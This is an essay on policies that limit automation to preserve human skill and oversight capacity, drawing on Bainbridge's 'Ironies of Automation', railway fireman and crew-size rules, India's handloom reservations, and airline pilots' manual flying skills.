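# Restricting automation to tasks beyond human ability as a safety and oversight policy

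## What the rule says and why human practice matters to oversight

Restricting automation to tasks beyond human ability is the most extreme of the policies that limit what machines may do so that people keep doing the rest. Some supporters of such limits want to protect jobs. The safety argument is that people who still do a kind of work keep the skill to notice when a machine does it badly and to take over from it. Psychologists and engineers have argued about this since at least 1951, at first over air traffic control, later over industrial plants and cockpits, and now over AI in medicine, software and government.

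*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives the example of an organisation that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff review the changes, but an automated checker does much of the detailed checking, and it works well. Reviews go faster, and fewer changes need a person to diagnose them unaided. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes in a way that the checker does not cover. The organisation's policy is for experienced staff to review the changes instead. It still has those staff, and they used to be good at this, but nobody knows whether they still are, because the job has not required it for a long time. Keeping them in practice would have slowed work every day and helped only on the rare day when the checker failed.

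### Four forms of restriction

Under a strict rule, people may use AI only for tasks that no human can do. A hospital could use it to detect ultrasound, which humans cannot hear, but not to read X-rays, because radiologists can do that. Nobody appears to have explicitly advocated this rule. The nearest proposals are milder, such as the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's principle that AI should complement professionals and not replace them, or Bill Gates's idea of reserving some work for people. The strict rule is still worth examining as the limiting case because it would preserve more human practice than any of the others.

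A complement rule lets AI assist people in a task but not replace them. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes close to this by restricting decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum's July 2026 article *The oversight paradox* notes that regulators do not accept a token human review, so the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh the data.

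A reserved task is a named task or job that a law or contract keeps for people even though a machine could do it. Illinois has done this with psychotherapy. A practice floor is looser, letting machines do a task but requiring people to keep doing a minimum amount of it. Gan and Gan describe one in American nuclear regulation. To stay on active status, a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming.

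One label can cover two of these forms. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, has a category of "AI-restricted" work. A team can put a security audit in this category because the consequences of a mistake call for direct human judgement, which makes the audit a reserved task. From time to time, the team also adds work it normally delegates to AI so that staff stay competent, which is a practice floor. Both look the same on a planning board, but only the practice floor depends on a claim about how people keep their skills.

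### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known case for that claim is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make the remaining human job harder than the original one. She drew on earlier studies of plant operators and pilots and reported no new experiment.

A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving the operator only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are the hard parts of the job, mostly watching the system and stepping in when it goes wrong.

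Operators also lose skill when they stop practicing. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills of this kind fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring the plant may now handle it like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge fades too, because people recall what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

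Besides skill, operators need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this and must act on very little information.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but someone still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

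Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps with little human direction. Bainbridge's operator had too little to look at, whereas an agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than its user can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Mitchell and colleagues call the result approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Too much information, like too little, can leave a supervisor present but not really checking.

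Bainbridge suggested an early version of the practice floor, in which operators would control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that suggestion was "laughable", practise on a simulator. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Practice does not help when a plant can fail within seconds and without warning. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response for such failures, and thought the plant should not be built if nobody could provide one and the costs of failure were unacceptable.

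Another argument in the paper counts against the strict rule. If an organisation brings in a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, a human monitor must use that same judgement to decide whether the computer's answers are acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The strict rule would put every human overseer in that position. People would keep all their current skills, but the only machines they oversaw would be doing work at which those skills fall short.

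*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, extends this to AI that automates a person's analysis. It argues that if a reviewer could judge the analysis without redoing it, the system would be redundant, and otherwise the reviewer would have to repeat the work the system was supposed to save. That seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, as with a completed sudoku. Whether people can oversee a machine that outperforms them depends heavily on how much easier its answers are to check than to find.

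### Dividing work by comparing people with machines

An older approach to automation was to compare people and machines function by function and give each function to whichever did it better. Its classic source is a report for the American Air Navigation Development Board, in which ten psychologists considered who should do what in future air traffic control. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, drew up these two lists:

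| People did better at | Machines did better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Long-term memory and recalling what is relevant | Deduction and calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
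| Judgement | |

The strict rule relies on the same kind of comparison with a different cut-off. Read literally, the lists give a machine every task it does better than people, while the strict rule gives it only the tasks people cannot do at all. Either way, the division goes out of date as machines improve, and Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that they could not foresee what machines people would build. The left-hand column is already dated. The World Economic Forum article cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The strongest model scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%.

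The report was also more cautious than its reputation as a list suggests. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors, urged "great caution" in assuming that they could take over from a broken machine, and warned that a pilot who relied on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control. They wanted human jobs to be active, because activity keeps people alert and proficient. They also proposed that machines monitor people, rather than the reverse, and prevent basic errors such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. This is a real alternative to preserving human practice, but it raises Bainbridge's question about the alarm, because somebody or something still has to notice when the monitor fails.

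In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the lists but objected to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe what a person does in terms that fit a machine, and someone can then usually build a machine that meets the description better. The method therefore tends to produce designs that leave people out. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent and machines are the reverse, and that the designer should ask how the two can do a task together.

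Jordan's view fits the complement rule much better than the strict one. Its weakness, at least for anyone drafting a regulation, is that it gives no criterion for choosing which tasks to automate. "Use them together" leaves open how much the person must do, and if the person does very little, Bainbridge's problem returns.

### Skill, oversight and employment

Arguments for restricting automation often mix three aims, and a rule can achieve one without achieving the others. The first is to preserve skill, which can be measured by how well people do the work without the machine. The second is to preserve oversight capacity, which is people's ability to notice a machine's error and correct it or take over in time. The third is to keep people employed.

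A law that requires a human signature on every decision keeps someone employed, but does little for that person's skill if the job is only signing. Bainbridge described something similar in automated plants, where workers who only monitored insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justified.

A practice floor can meet the safety goal without protecting jobs. Gan and Gan point out that an organisation can preserve its ability to check work without preserving every task through which people learned to do it, provided that simulations or designed exercises teach as well as the tasks themselves. A power company could, in principle, keep a small, well-drilled crew and dismiss everyone else.

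Even skilled experts can't provide oversight if they lack the time, information or authority to overrule the machine. Practice can also preserve some skill but not enough. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulated 100 agents who delegate work to a highly capable AI. With no intervention, human capability settled at 0.159, far below the model's resilience threshold of 0.5. Requiring one AI-free day in a five-day week raised it to 0.305, which is 92% higher but still well short of the threshold. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't describe an actual workplace, but a real minimum practice requirement could fail in the same way, by slowing the loss of skill without leaving people able to take over.

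Oversight sometimes needs less skill than the work itself. An operator who could not run a process by hand can still stop it safely if shutting it down is simple and does little harm. Pilots cannot simply shut down an aircraft in flight, which is one reason their manual skill has received so much attention.

*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) does not require every worker or citizen to be able to reproduce an AI's output unaided, and it accepts that compulsory manual routines can waste time and reinforce hierarchy. It treats maintaining human capacity as essential where a system contributes to something consequential, where others take its output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and where the people affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or ask for a revision. It warns of a chain of people who each assume that someone else still understands the work.

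### Distinctions that affect the evidence

"Complement" has two meanings in this debate. In economics, a technology complements workers if it raises the value of their labour and substitutes for them if it lowers that value. Team complementarity means that a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. Either kind can occur without the other. A radiologist and an AI might read scans better together than separately, and so much faster that the hospital needs half as many radiologists. A legal requirement for human signatures could raise the demand for signatories without improving accuracy.

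A person and a computer working together also do not always outperform either one alone. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In later work by Ephrath and Young, manual control did better on a single simple control task, while the autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. A complement rule that required or banned assistance everywhere would have been wrong in one of those settings.

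Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that maintained it. The most-cited possible case is the fall in endoscopists' unaided detection rate after AI entered their clinics. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine does the work novices used to learn from. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing both terms along with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning something wrong from an AI's mistakes. A practice floor for qualified staff might prevent deskilling without helping trainees who have no skill to maintain. Researchers can look for deskilling by testing the same people before and after a machine arrives, but to find never-skilling they need a comparison group who learned without it.

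People can also miss a machine's errors when their skills are intact. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice and to miss problems it fails to flag. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors at a rate of around 55% even though the information they needed to catch the problem was available. Loss of attention is a separate problem. An expert who has stopped following events may not know what state the system is in, even if they are still skilled and don't trust the machine too much.

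Studies do not always let readers tell these apart. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, a 2025 medical review, reports that more than a third of advanced medical students in one study missed wrong answers from a language model. The students may have lacked the medical knowledge to spot the errors, or had it and deferred to the model. Testing the same students on the same cases without the model would help show which explanation is right.

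Practice without the machine should help with lost skill, while rotating supervisors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is meant to help with attention. Automation bias may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that it affects experts too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. A rule that keeps people in practice could therefore preserve their skill without making them any less inclined to accept a bad recommendation.

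### Four questions for any restriction

Whether a restriction governs a railway, a clinic or a software team, judging it comes down to four questions.

1. What was restricted? A ban on a machine, a ban on replacing a worker and a minimum number of hours of practice have different effects, even when their supporters describe them in the same words.
2. Did human skill hold? The best evidence is unaided performance, measured before and after the change or against a comparable group. Good results with the machine switched on cannot answer this.
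3. What did the restriction cost? The bill may include wages and slower work, and also harm to people whom the machine would have served better.
4. Could anyone enforce it? An inspector can count shifts or look for a signature. It is much harder to establish that the person who signed had formed a judgement, or that the hours of practice taught anything.

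## Railway firemen and Indian handlooms: two rules that kept work for people

American railways kept firemen on locomotives that had no fire to tend, and India still bans power looms from weaving certain kinds of cloth. Both rules reserved tasks for people, and both are old enough to have left a record. The firemen's union defended its rule mainly on safety grounds, while the Indian government wanted to protect weavers' livelihoods and a traditional craft.

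### Firemen without fires

A steam locomotive normally carried an engineer, who drove it, and a fireman, who fed the firebox with coal or oil. The rest of the time the fireman watched the track, called out signals and looked back along the train on curves. He had little time for this when he shoveled coal by hand, but more on engines with a mechanical stoker or an oil burner, where he mostly adjusted valves.

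Diesel-electric locomotives, which began hauling passenger trains around 1935, had no firebox, so some railways decided they did not need a fireman. Engineers had long driven self-propelled passenger cars alone. The Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad's contract required two men in the cab of every ordinary locomotive but did not cover the new streamliners. Time magazine reported that the railway hired one engineer for each of its diesels and installed a "dead man's control", which stopped the train if the engineer let go of the throttle.

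Diesels did bring some new work, because somebody had to look after the engine room behind the cab. Some railways gave this work to maintainers, who had workshop training that firemen lacked. In 1949 President Truman appointed a board to investigate a later dispute over diesel crews. Its *Report to the President by the Emergency Board* (Taylor, Lewis and Osborne, 1949) found that a number of early diesels had covered considerable distances with an engineer, a maintainer and no fireman, and had kept to schedule with a satisfactory safety record.

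The Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen, the firemen's union, moved quickly to save the job. In 1935 and 1936 it signed agreements with the first railways to buy diesels, including the Burlington, and on 28 February 1937 it won a national agreement. Railways now had to employ a fireman, taken from the existing ranks of firemen, on every diesel that pulled a streamlined or main-line through passenger train, and on any other diesel with more than 90,000 pounds of weight on its driving wheels.

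At first this created only about 230 new posts. The union's president told local officials that the jobs on locomotives the railways had not yet bought mattered more, and he was right, because diesels went on to replace steam. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the firemen were fully protected from losing their jobs to diesels. Railways profited from diesels by running heavier trains at higher average speeds and spending less on fuel, rather than by cutting engine crews.

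Other trades had no such protection. Boilermakers lost a lot of work to diesel locomotives, and blacksmiths and machinists lost some, while electricians gained. The agreement also did not serve all firemen equally. The Brotherhood did not admit Black members, and the board refused a request from A. Philip Randolph and Benjamin McLaurin to take part in the 1949 hearings on behalf of a committee organising Black firemen.

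### The safety argument

By the 1940s railways were coupling as many as four diesel units together, and the union asked for two firemen on every road diesel of up to four units. It argued that one fireman could not tend the engines in the engine room while also watching the track from the cab and being ready to take over if the engineer collapsed. The union denied wanting "featherbedding", the usual term for paying people to do unnecessary work.

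Much of the evidence Taylor and colleagues collected weakened the case for a second fireman. Crews could see far better from a diesel cab than from a steam locomotive. The union's own witnesses estimated that firemen spent about 30% of running time in the engine room, and the railways' estimate was much lower. Firemen spent most of that time on routine patrols, and alarms in the cab signalled nearly all serious faults. Firemen on electric locomotives also left the engineer alone to tend a boiler, yet the union did not claim that this was unsafe. Diesels also had a better accident record than steam locomotives.

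The good safety record of those diesels is weaker evidence on whether railways needed the first fireman, because most of them carried one. The early trains with no fireman are a closer test, but there were few of them and they had maintainers on board.

The union also had to explain why the second lookout had to be a fireman. On most freight trains, the head brakeman rode in the cab while the fireman was in the engine room. If safety required only that somebody sit beside the engineer, the brakeman met the requirement at no extra cost. The union replied that the brakeman's other duties got in the way and that he lacked a fireman's training as a lookout. This is a reasonable objection, but his lack of training would also be a reason to train him.

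The railways estimated that a second fireman would cost more than $40 million a year. Taylor and colleagues observed that this would use up a substantial part of what the railways gained from diesels.

An earlier board had recommended against a larger standard crew in 1943 but accepted part of the safety argument. It thought the fireman should stay in the cab whenever a high-speed, main-line passenger train with several diesel units was moving. Railways adopted this as a rule, and the train had to stop if the engines needed attention. According to the union, firemen often broke the rule and went back to the engine room anyway, because stopping made the train late. An unscheduled stop also made a rear-end collision more likely. A railway could easily show that it had put a fireman on the train, but it could not easily show that he had watched the track throughout the journey.

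The weight limit also caused disputes. In 1947 the Pennsylvania Railroad was running three yard diesels without firemen. They had 88,000 pounds on their driving wheels, just under the 90,000-pound limit. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 061 Report* says the Brotherhood responded by sending a strike ballot to all its members on that railway. Two years later the union asked for an end to the weight exception in yard service. A numerical threshold is easy to check, but employers can avoid the rule by buying equipment that falls just under it.

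### How engineers learned after the firemen left

By the early 1960s the railways wanted to remove the first fireman from freight trains and yards. The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963) reported management's estimate that firemen and other workers it considered unnecessary cost $600 million a year. Management said that railways competing with trucks, barges and pipelines could not afford this. A presidential commission studied the dispute and reported in February 1962. According to the Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 154 Report*, the commission's railway members reluctantly accepted its recommendations in general, while its union members filed dissents or separate statements.

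In 1963, after nearly four years of unsuccessful talks and with a national strike looming, Congress passed *Public Law 88-108*, which sent the dispute to binding arbitration. It was the first time Congress had imposed arbitration in a peacetime labour dispute. The firemen's union was small relative to the disruption it could cause. The Presidential Emergency Board's *PEB 164 Report* gives its strength around that time as 27,800 of the 670,000 people who worked for the large railways.

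The arbitrators made their award on 26 November 1963. According to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964), they set procedures for reducing the number of firemen on diesels and sent the question of overall crew size back for further handling. The railways could abolish up to 90% of firemen's posts in freight and yard service, but long-serving firemen could generally keep theirs until they left. The award expired, and a later emergency board, in its *PEB 177 Report*, saw no use in repeating to the President arguments that everybody already knew. The two sides were still in court over firemen in 1969.

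Firemen also went on to become engineers, which the argument about lookouts did not capture. A fireman rode beside an engineer on the same routes, in all weathers, and learned the signals, the gradients and the handling of a heavy train before he drove one himself. A railway that abolished his job saved a wage but lost this way of training its next engineers. The danger was never-skilling, where new engineers never learn the work, rather than deskilling, since existing engineers would still be driving every day.

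By long-established practice, southern railways promoted only white firemen to engineer, even if a Black fireman knew the road as well as anyone.

A training programme replaced this informal apprenticeship. By 1972 the firemen's union had merged into the United Transportation Union, which signed the *Mediation Agreement* (1972) with the railways on 19 July that year. The agreement required each railway to set up and maintain formal training which, combined with practice on the job, would speed up the promotion of firemen to engineers. Federal rules now also govern how engineers qualify, and railways recruit many of them from conductors.

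This was an early version of the designed training Gan and Gan have in mind. Training engineers by having them ride along for years was slow and expensive, and it required a paid post on each locomotive whether or not anyone there was close to promotion. The agreement does not show that the new engineers were as good as the old ones. Finding out would require comparing the two groups on the same kind of work and allowing for changes in trains and signals.

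Under later wage agreements, engineers received an extra $4 per basic day for working without a fireman on locomotives that would previously have carried one. This compensated the engineers but did not train anyone or put a second person in the cab.

### The federal rule on two-person crews

The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. The conductor is in charge of the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. More recently, some railways have begun running trains with only an engineer.

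In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the United States, proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A federal court overturned that decision in 2021, partly because the agency had also tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. The agency then started again and issued *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* in April 2024.

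The rule requires at least two crew members on most trains, but unlike the 1937 agreement it gives railways a way to show that they do not need the second person. The Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) sets out how this works:

| Railway | What it must do to run a one-person crew |
| --- | --- |
| Small or regional, with a one-person operation at least two years old when the rule took effect | Notify the agency, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter, which brakes the train if the engineer stops responding |
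| Small or regional, starting a new operation without hazardous materials | The same |
| Small or regional, starting to carry hazardous materials with one person | Obtain the agency's approval, with a detailed risk assessment |
| One of the largest freight railways | The same approval |

The agency approves a one-person operation if it finds that the operation would be at least as safe as one with a two-person crew. It publishes each application for 60 days of comment, normally decides within 120 days, and requires annual safety data from the railways it approves.

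Eight railways and trade associations challenged the rule. On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one, so it remains in force. The judges disagreed mainly about evidence. The majority accepted several reasons for caution. Some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. Positive train control, which automatically prevents some collisions and derailments, does not do all of a conductor's work, and the agency identified eight safety functions it does not perform. A lone engineer who falls ill has nobody on board to help. Former crew members also described accidents that a second person had prevented. In one case, the horn and bell failed to warn a small child on the track, and the conductor ran out onto the front of the engine.

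Judge Branch, dissenting, pointed out that the agency had not identified any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic. The agency also relied on a later accident in North Dakota, where a crew of several people helped to contain the damage, but both trains that collided had more than one person aboard.

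The dissent is right that the statistics are weak. The agency cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, but most American trains had at least two people aboard, so one-person crews cannot be the main cause. The rise might still be a reason to keep a safeguard. The majority thought that regulators need not wait for a disaster, because serious rail accidents are rare and a reliable comparison of crew sizes could require many of them.

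The same shortage of data makes the approval test difficult, because a railway must show that one person would be as safe as two and nobody has good figures for the difference. The industry called the standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice", and the majority replied that the industry had offered no support for this claim. When the Georgia Central Railroad withdrew its application, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen celebrated the withdrawal as a win for two-person crews. Annual reports from approved railways could eventually supply some of the missing evidence, but only if the agency approves enough applications.

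The official cost estimate is $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for maintaining exceptions and applying for approval. It leaves out the wages that railways might have saved with smaller crews. The agency reasoned that railways already running two-person crews would incur no new cost. Their present payroll would not rise, but they could lose savings they had hoped to make later. The majority considered those savings speculative, since a railway could still apply for approval. Judge Branch thought leaving them out was reason enough to strike down the rule.

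Congress may make the requirement harder to change. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54–11 to add the Railway Safety Act, which includes a two-person mandate, to a transport funding bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). Railways say the measure would cost them billions, FreightWaves reported in *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

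The 2024 rule protects oversight capacity more directly than skill, by keeping a second person on the train who can notice a mistake or secure the train after a breakdown. It may also help conductors train to become engineers, but the agency did not rely on that to justify the rule. Training alone would require a second person only on trains where someone was learning.

### Cloth reserved for handlooms

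Governments had tried to keep textile work from machines long before this. An English statute of 1551 banned gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. Clothiers used them anyway, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1809.

India's rule reserves particular products for handlooms but leaves power looms legal. The *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* came into force on 31 March 1986 and allows the government to name textile articles that only handlooms may produce. It defines a handloom as any loom other than a power loom. An advisory committee recommends what to reserve. According to a summary by the People's Archive of Rural India, the committee can consider how much employment handloom production is likely to create, the interests of people in the industry and the need to keep the industry going. The government can exempt articles for export or for research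 into handlooms.

The government originally reserved 22 articles and cut the list to 11 in 1996. The list still includes saris, dhotis, towels, lungis, blankets, shawls and some furnishing fabrics. Each has its own technical specification, so the law does not reserve every sari. Apparel Resources, a trade news site, describes the reserved saris and dhotis as silk and cotton ones with borders of zari, or metallic thread.

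Enforcement was slow to begin. Power-loom owners challenged the Act in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold it until 1993. Officials then had to find out how a piece of cloth had been made, which is much harder than counting the people in a locomotive cab. Owners can legally use power looms to weave unreserved cloth. They break the law only when they weave a reserved article, and they can switch back before an inspector arrives. Once the cloth leaves the shed, a trader can sell it as handloom work to a customer who cannot tell the difference.

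Under the Government of India's *Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Rules 1986*, an officer sends a sample of the cloth to a laboratory, which uses chemical analysis or another method to determine which kind of loom produced it. The officer keeps another part of the sample in safe custody. If the owner has broken the law, the officer can seize the power loom.

Bhanushali (2021) reports that government officials inspected 971,163 power looms over three years to enforce the rules and lodged 166 initial police reports, or about one for every 5,850 inspections. We cannot tell from this ratio how common evasion was, because owners may have obeyed in expectation of an inspection, or inspectors may have missed nearly all the offences. A better test would be to buy cloth sold as handloom from ordinary shops and send it to a laboratory.

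Workers were also better placed to report violations of the firemen's rule than of the handloom rule. If a railway ran a diesel without a fireman, other railway workers could see it, and their union had a reason to complain and the power to strike. A handloom weaver who loses a customer to power-loom cloth may never learn which shed made it, and has no colleagues inside to ask.

The Act protects a craft more directly than the railway agreement did. A fireman on a diesel no longer practised firing a boiler, whereas a weaver making a reserved sari still has to weave it by hand. But a reservation helps only if customers buy the cloth at prices weavers can live on. India's handloom censuses counted about 6.5 million workers in 1995–96 and about 3.5 million in 2019–20. The Act may have slowed this decline, but it did not stop it.

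### Products reserved for small firms

A much larger Indian policy reserved manufactured products for small firms and limited how much plant and machinery those firms could own. It began in 1967 and eventually covered more than 800 products. The government expected small firms to employ more people for each rupee of investment. Firms could use machines, so the policy limited scale rather than banning automation, but like the handloom law, it was based on the assumption that keeping out a more productive competitor would protect jobs.

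The limits gave a successful firm a reason to stay small, or to divide itself into several small firms on paper. When India opened its markets in the 1990s, foreign manufacturers could sell goods there that large Indian factories were not allowed to make, so the reservation no longer kept large competitors out. The government began shortening the list in 1997 and removed the last 20 products in 2015.

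The economists Martin, Nataraj and Harrison used the removals to test how the policy had affected employment. Their study, *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (2017), relied on products coming off the list in different years. This let them follow factories before and after their products lost protection, and compare them with factories whose products were still protected. They also compared districts by the share of their earlier employment in the affected products.

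Between 2000 and 2007, employment and wages grew faster in the districts more exposed to the removals. Small, established producers tended to shrink, but growth among new entrants and larger factories more than made up for it. The reservation had protected particular firms, but it appears to have held back employment overall.

The comparison between districts could mislead if the more exposed ones would have grown faster anyway. Tracking factories as well reduces this concern, because products lost protection at different times. The result applies most directly to restrictions on firm size. A large factory that takes over a small one's market may still need many workers, whereas a machine that replaces a weaver may not. A district can also gain jobs while the people who lost theirs stay out of work, particularly if they are older or cannot move to where the new factories are hiring.

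## Airline cockpits: automatic flight and the practice of manual flying

The evidence on skill is much better for airline pilots than for railway engineers, because researchers can put pilots in a realistic simulator, switch off the automation and measure how they fly. Airlines kept two pilots in the cockpit while machines took over most of the flying, so the argument over cockpit automation is mainly about practice and much less about jobs.

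### What each system takes over

An airliner has several automatic systems, which pilots can use in different combinations. The flight director calculates how the pilot should move the controls and displays this as a cue. The autopilot moves the controls itself. The autothrottle adjusts engine power, and modern versions can do so from takeoff to touchdown. Pilots who fly on "raw data" use the basic instruments without the autopilot or flight director.

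The flight management computer does most of the navigation. Before departure, the pilots enter the route as a series of waypoints, with courses, altitudes and speeds. The computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position, and directs the aircraft to each waypoint in turn. A separate alerting system monitors the instruments, identifies many kinds of failure and recommends what to do.

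Pilots set up these systems, talk to air traffic control, deal with anything unexpected and check the machines' work. When the computer picks the point at which to start descending, for example, the crew should make their own rough calculation. Pilots also fly by hand around takeoff and landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that pilots use automation for 90% of flight time. In data from three large airlines, manual flying averaged less than five minutes per flight, according to *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, a regional safety group of the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

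### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 216 passengers and 12 crew. Over the Atlantic, the captain went to rest and left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, in which the computers no longer stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

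The aircraft could still fly normally. When airspeed readings become unreliable, pilots are supposed to hold a known nose angle and engine power until the readings return, and the probes cleared within about a minute. But the copilot who was flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but this crew never carried out that recovery. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

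The *Final Report* (2012) by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, lists "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes of the Air France 447 accident. The English wording is from a translation quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). Those inputs suggest a lack of manual skill. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

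The BEA also concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled, despite a prolonged warning and heavy shaking. The warning was sometimes misleading. At very low speeds the computers treated the speed measurements as invalid and silenced it, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. More practice in manual flying might have prevented the first sharp pull on the controls, but it would have helped less once the crew did not know what was wrong.

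This was the sudden handover Bainbridge had warned about, but one accident cannot show how often pilots fail to cope with it. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

### Hand control and keeping track of the flight

Flying by hand involves both handling the aircraft and following procedures, and these skills seem to fade at different rates. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of where they were in them.

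Airline pilots don't go months without flying, but they let automation handle many flying tasks. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether this affects pilots' skills in a similar way to a long break from flying. They had 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, fly a simulator with different amounts of automation.

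The pilots' hand control was mostly intact. Flying the arrival on raw data, they missed 7 of 48 speed targets and 5 of 48 altitude targets. With full automation they missed 4 speed targets and 1 altitude target, and the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy period after breaking off an approach, when they missed 12 of 32 speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

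They did much worse without the flight management computer, when they had to navigate by radio beacon. They still knew how to use the equipment, and all but one tuned the beacon correctly, but they had trouble keeping up with the flight. Four read the altitude from the chart and said it aloud but failed to begin the descent. Seven missed or misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the approach, and three descended below the minimum permitted altitude. One pilot completed the exercise without a mistake.

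Casner and colleagues then introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts that would normally identify them. The numbers below are out of 16 pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
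| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The airspeed fault resembled the one on Air France 447. Nearly every pilot diagnosed it eventually, but most followed the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Half of them set off this warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, as they should have, but only five increased engine power.

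Attention may explain some of these errors. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suspect that some pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and lost the skill as a result. That is plausible, but a correlation among 16 volunteers cannot establish it, since pilots who were already weaker at navigation might also let their minds wander more.

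The study also lacked an earlier test of the same pilots and a comparison group who had flown without automation. It therefore shows that these pilots were bad at navigating without the computer, but is weaker evidence that they had once been good at it. Some loss of skill is still likely, because they had all trained thoroughly with radio beacons and none still practised. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on flying by hand may not apply to future pilots who receive less initial manual training.

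### Recent practice matters more than experience

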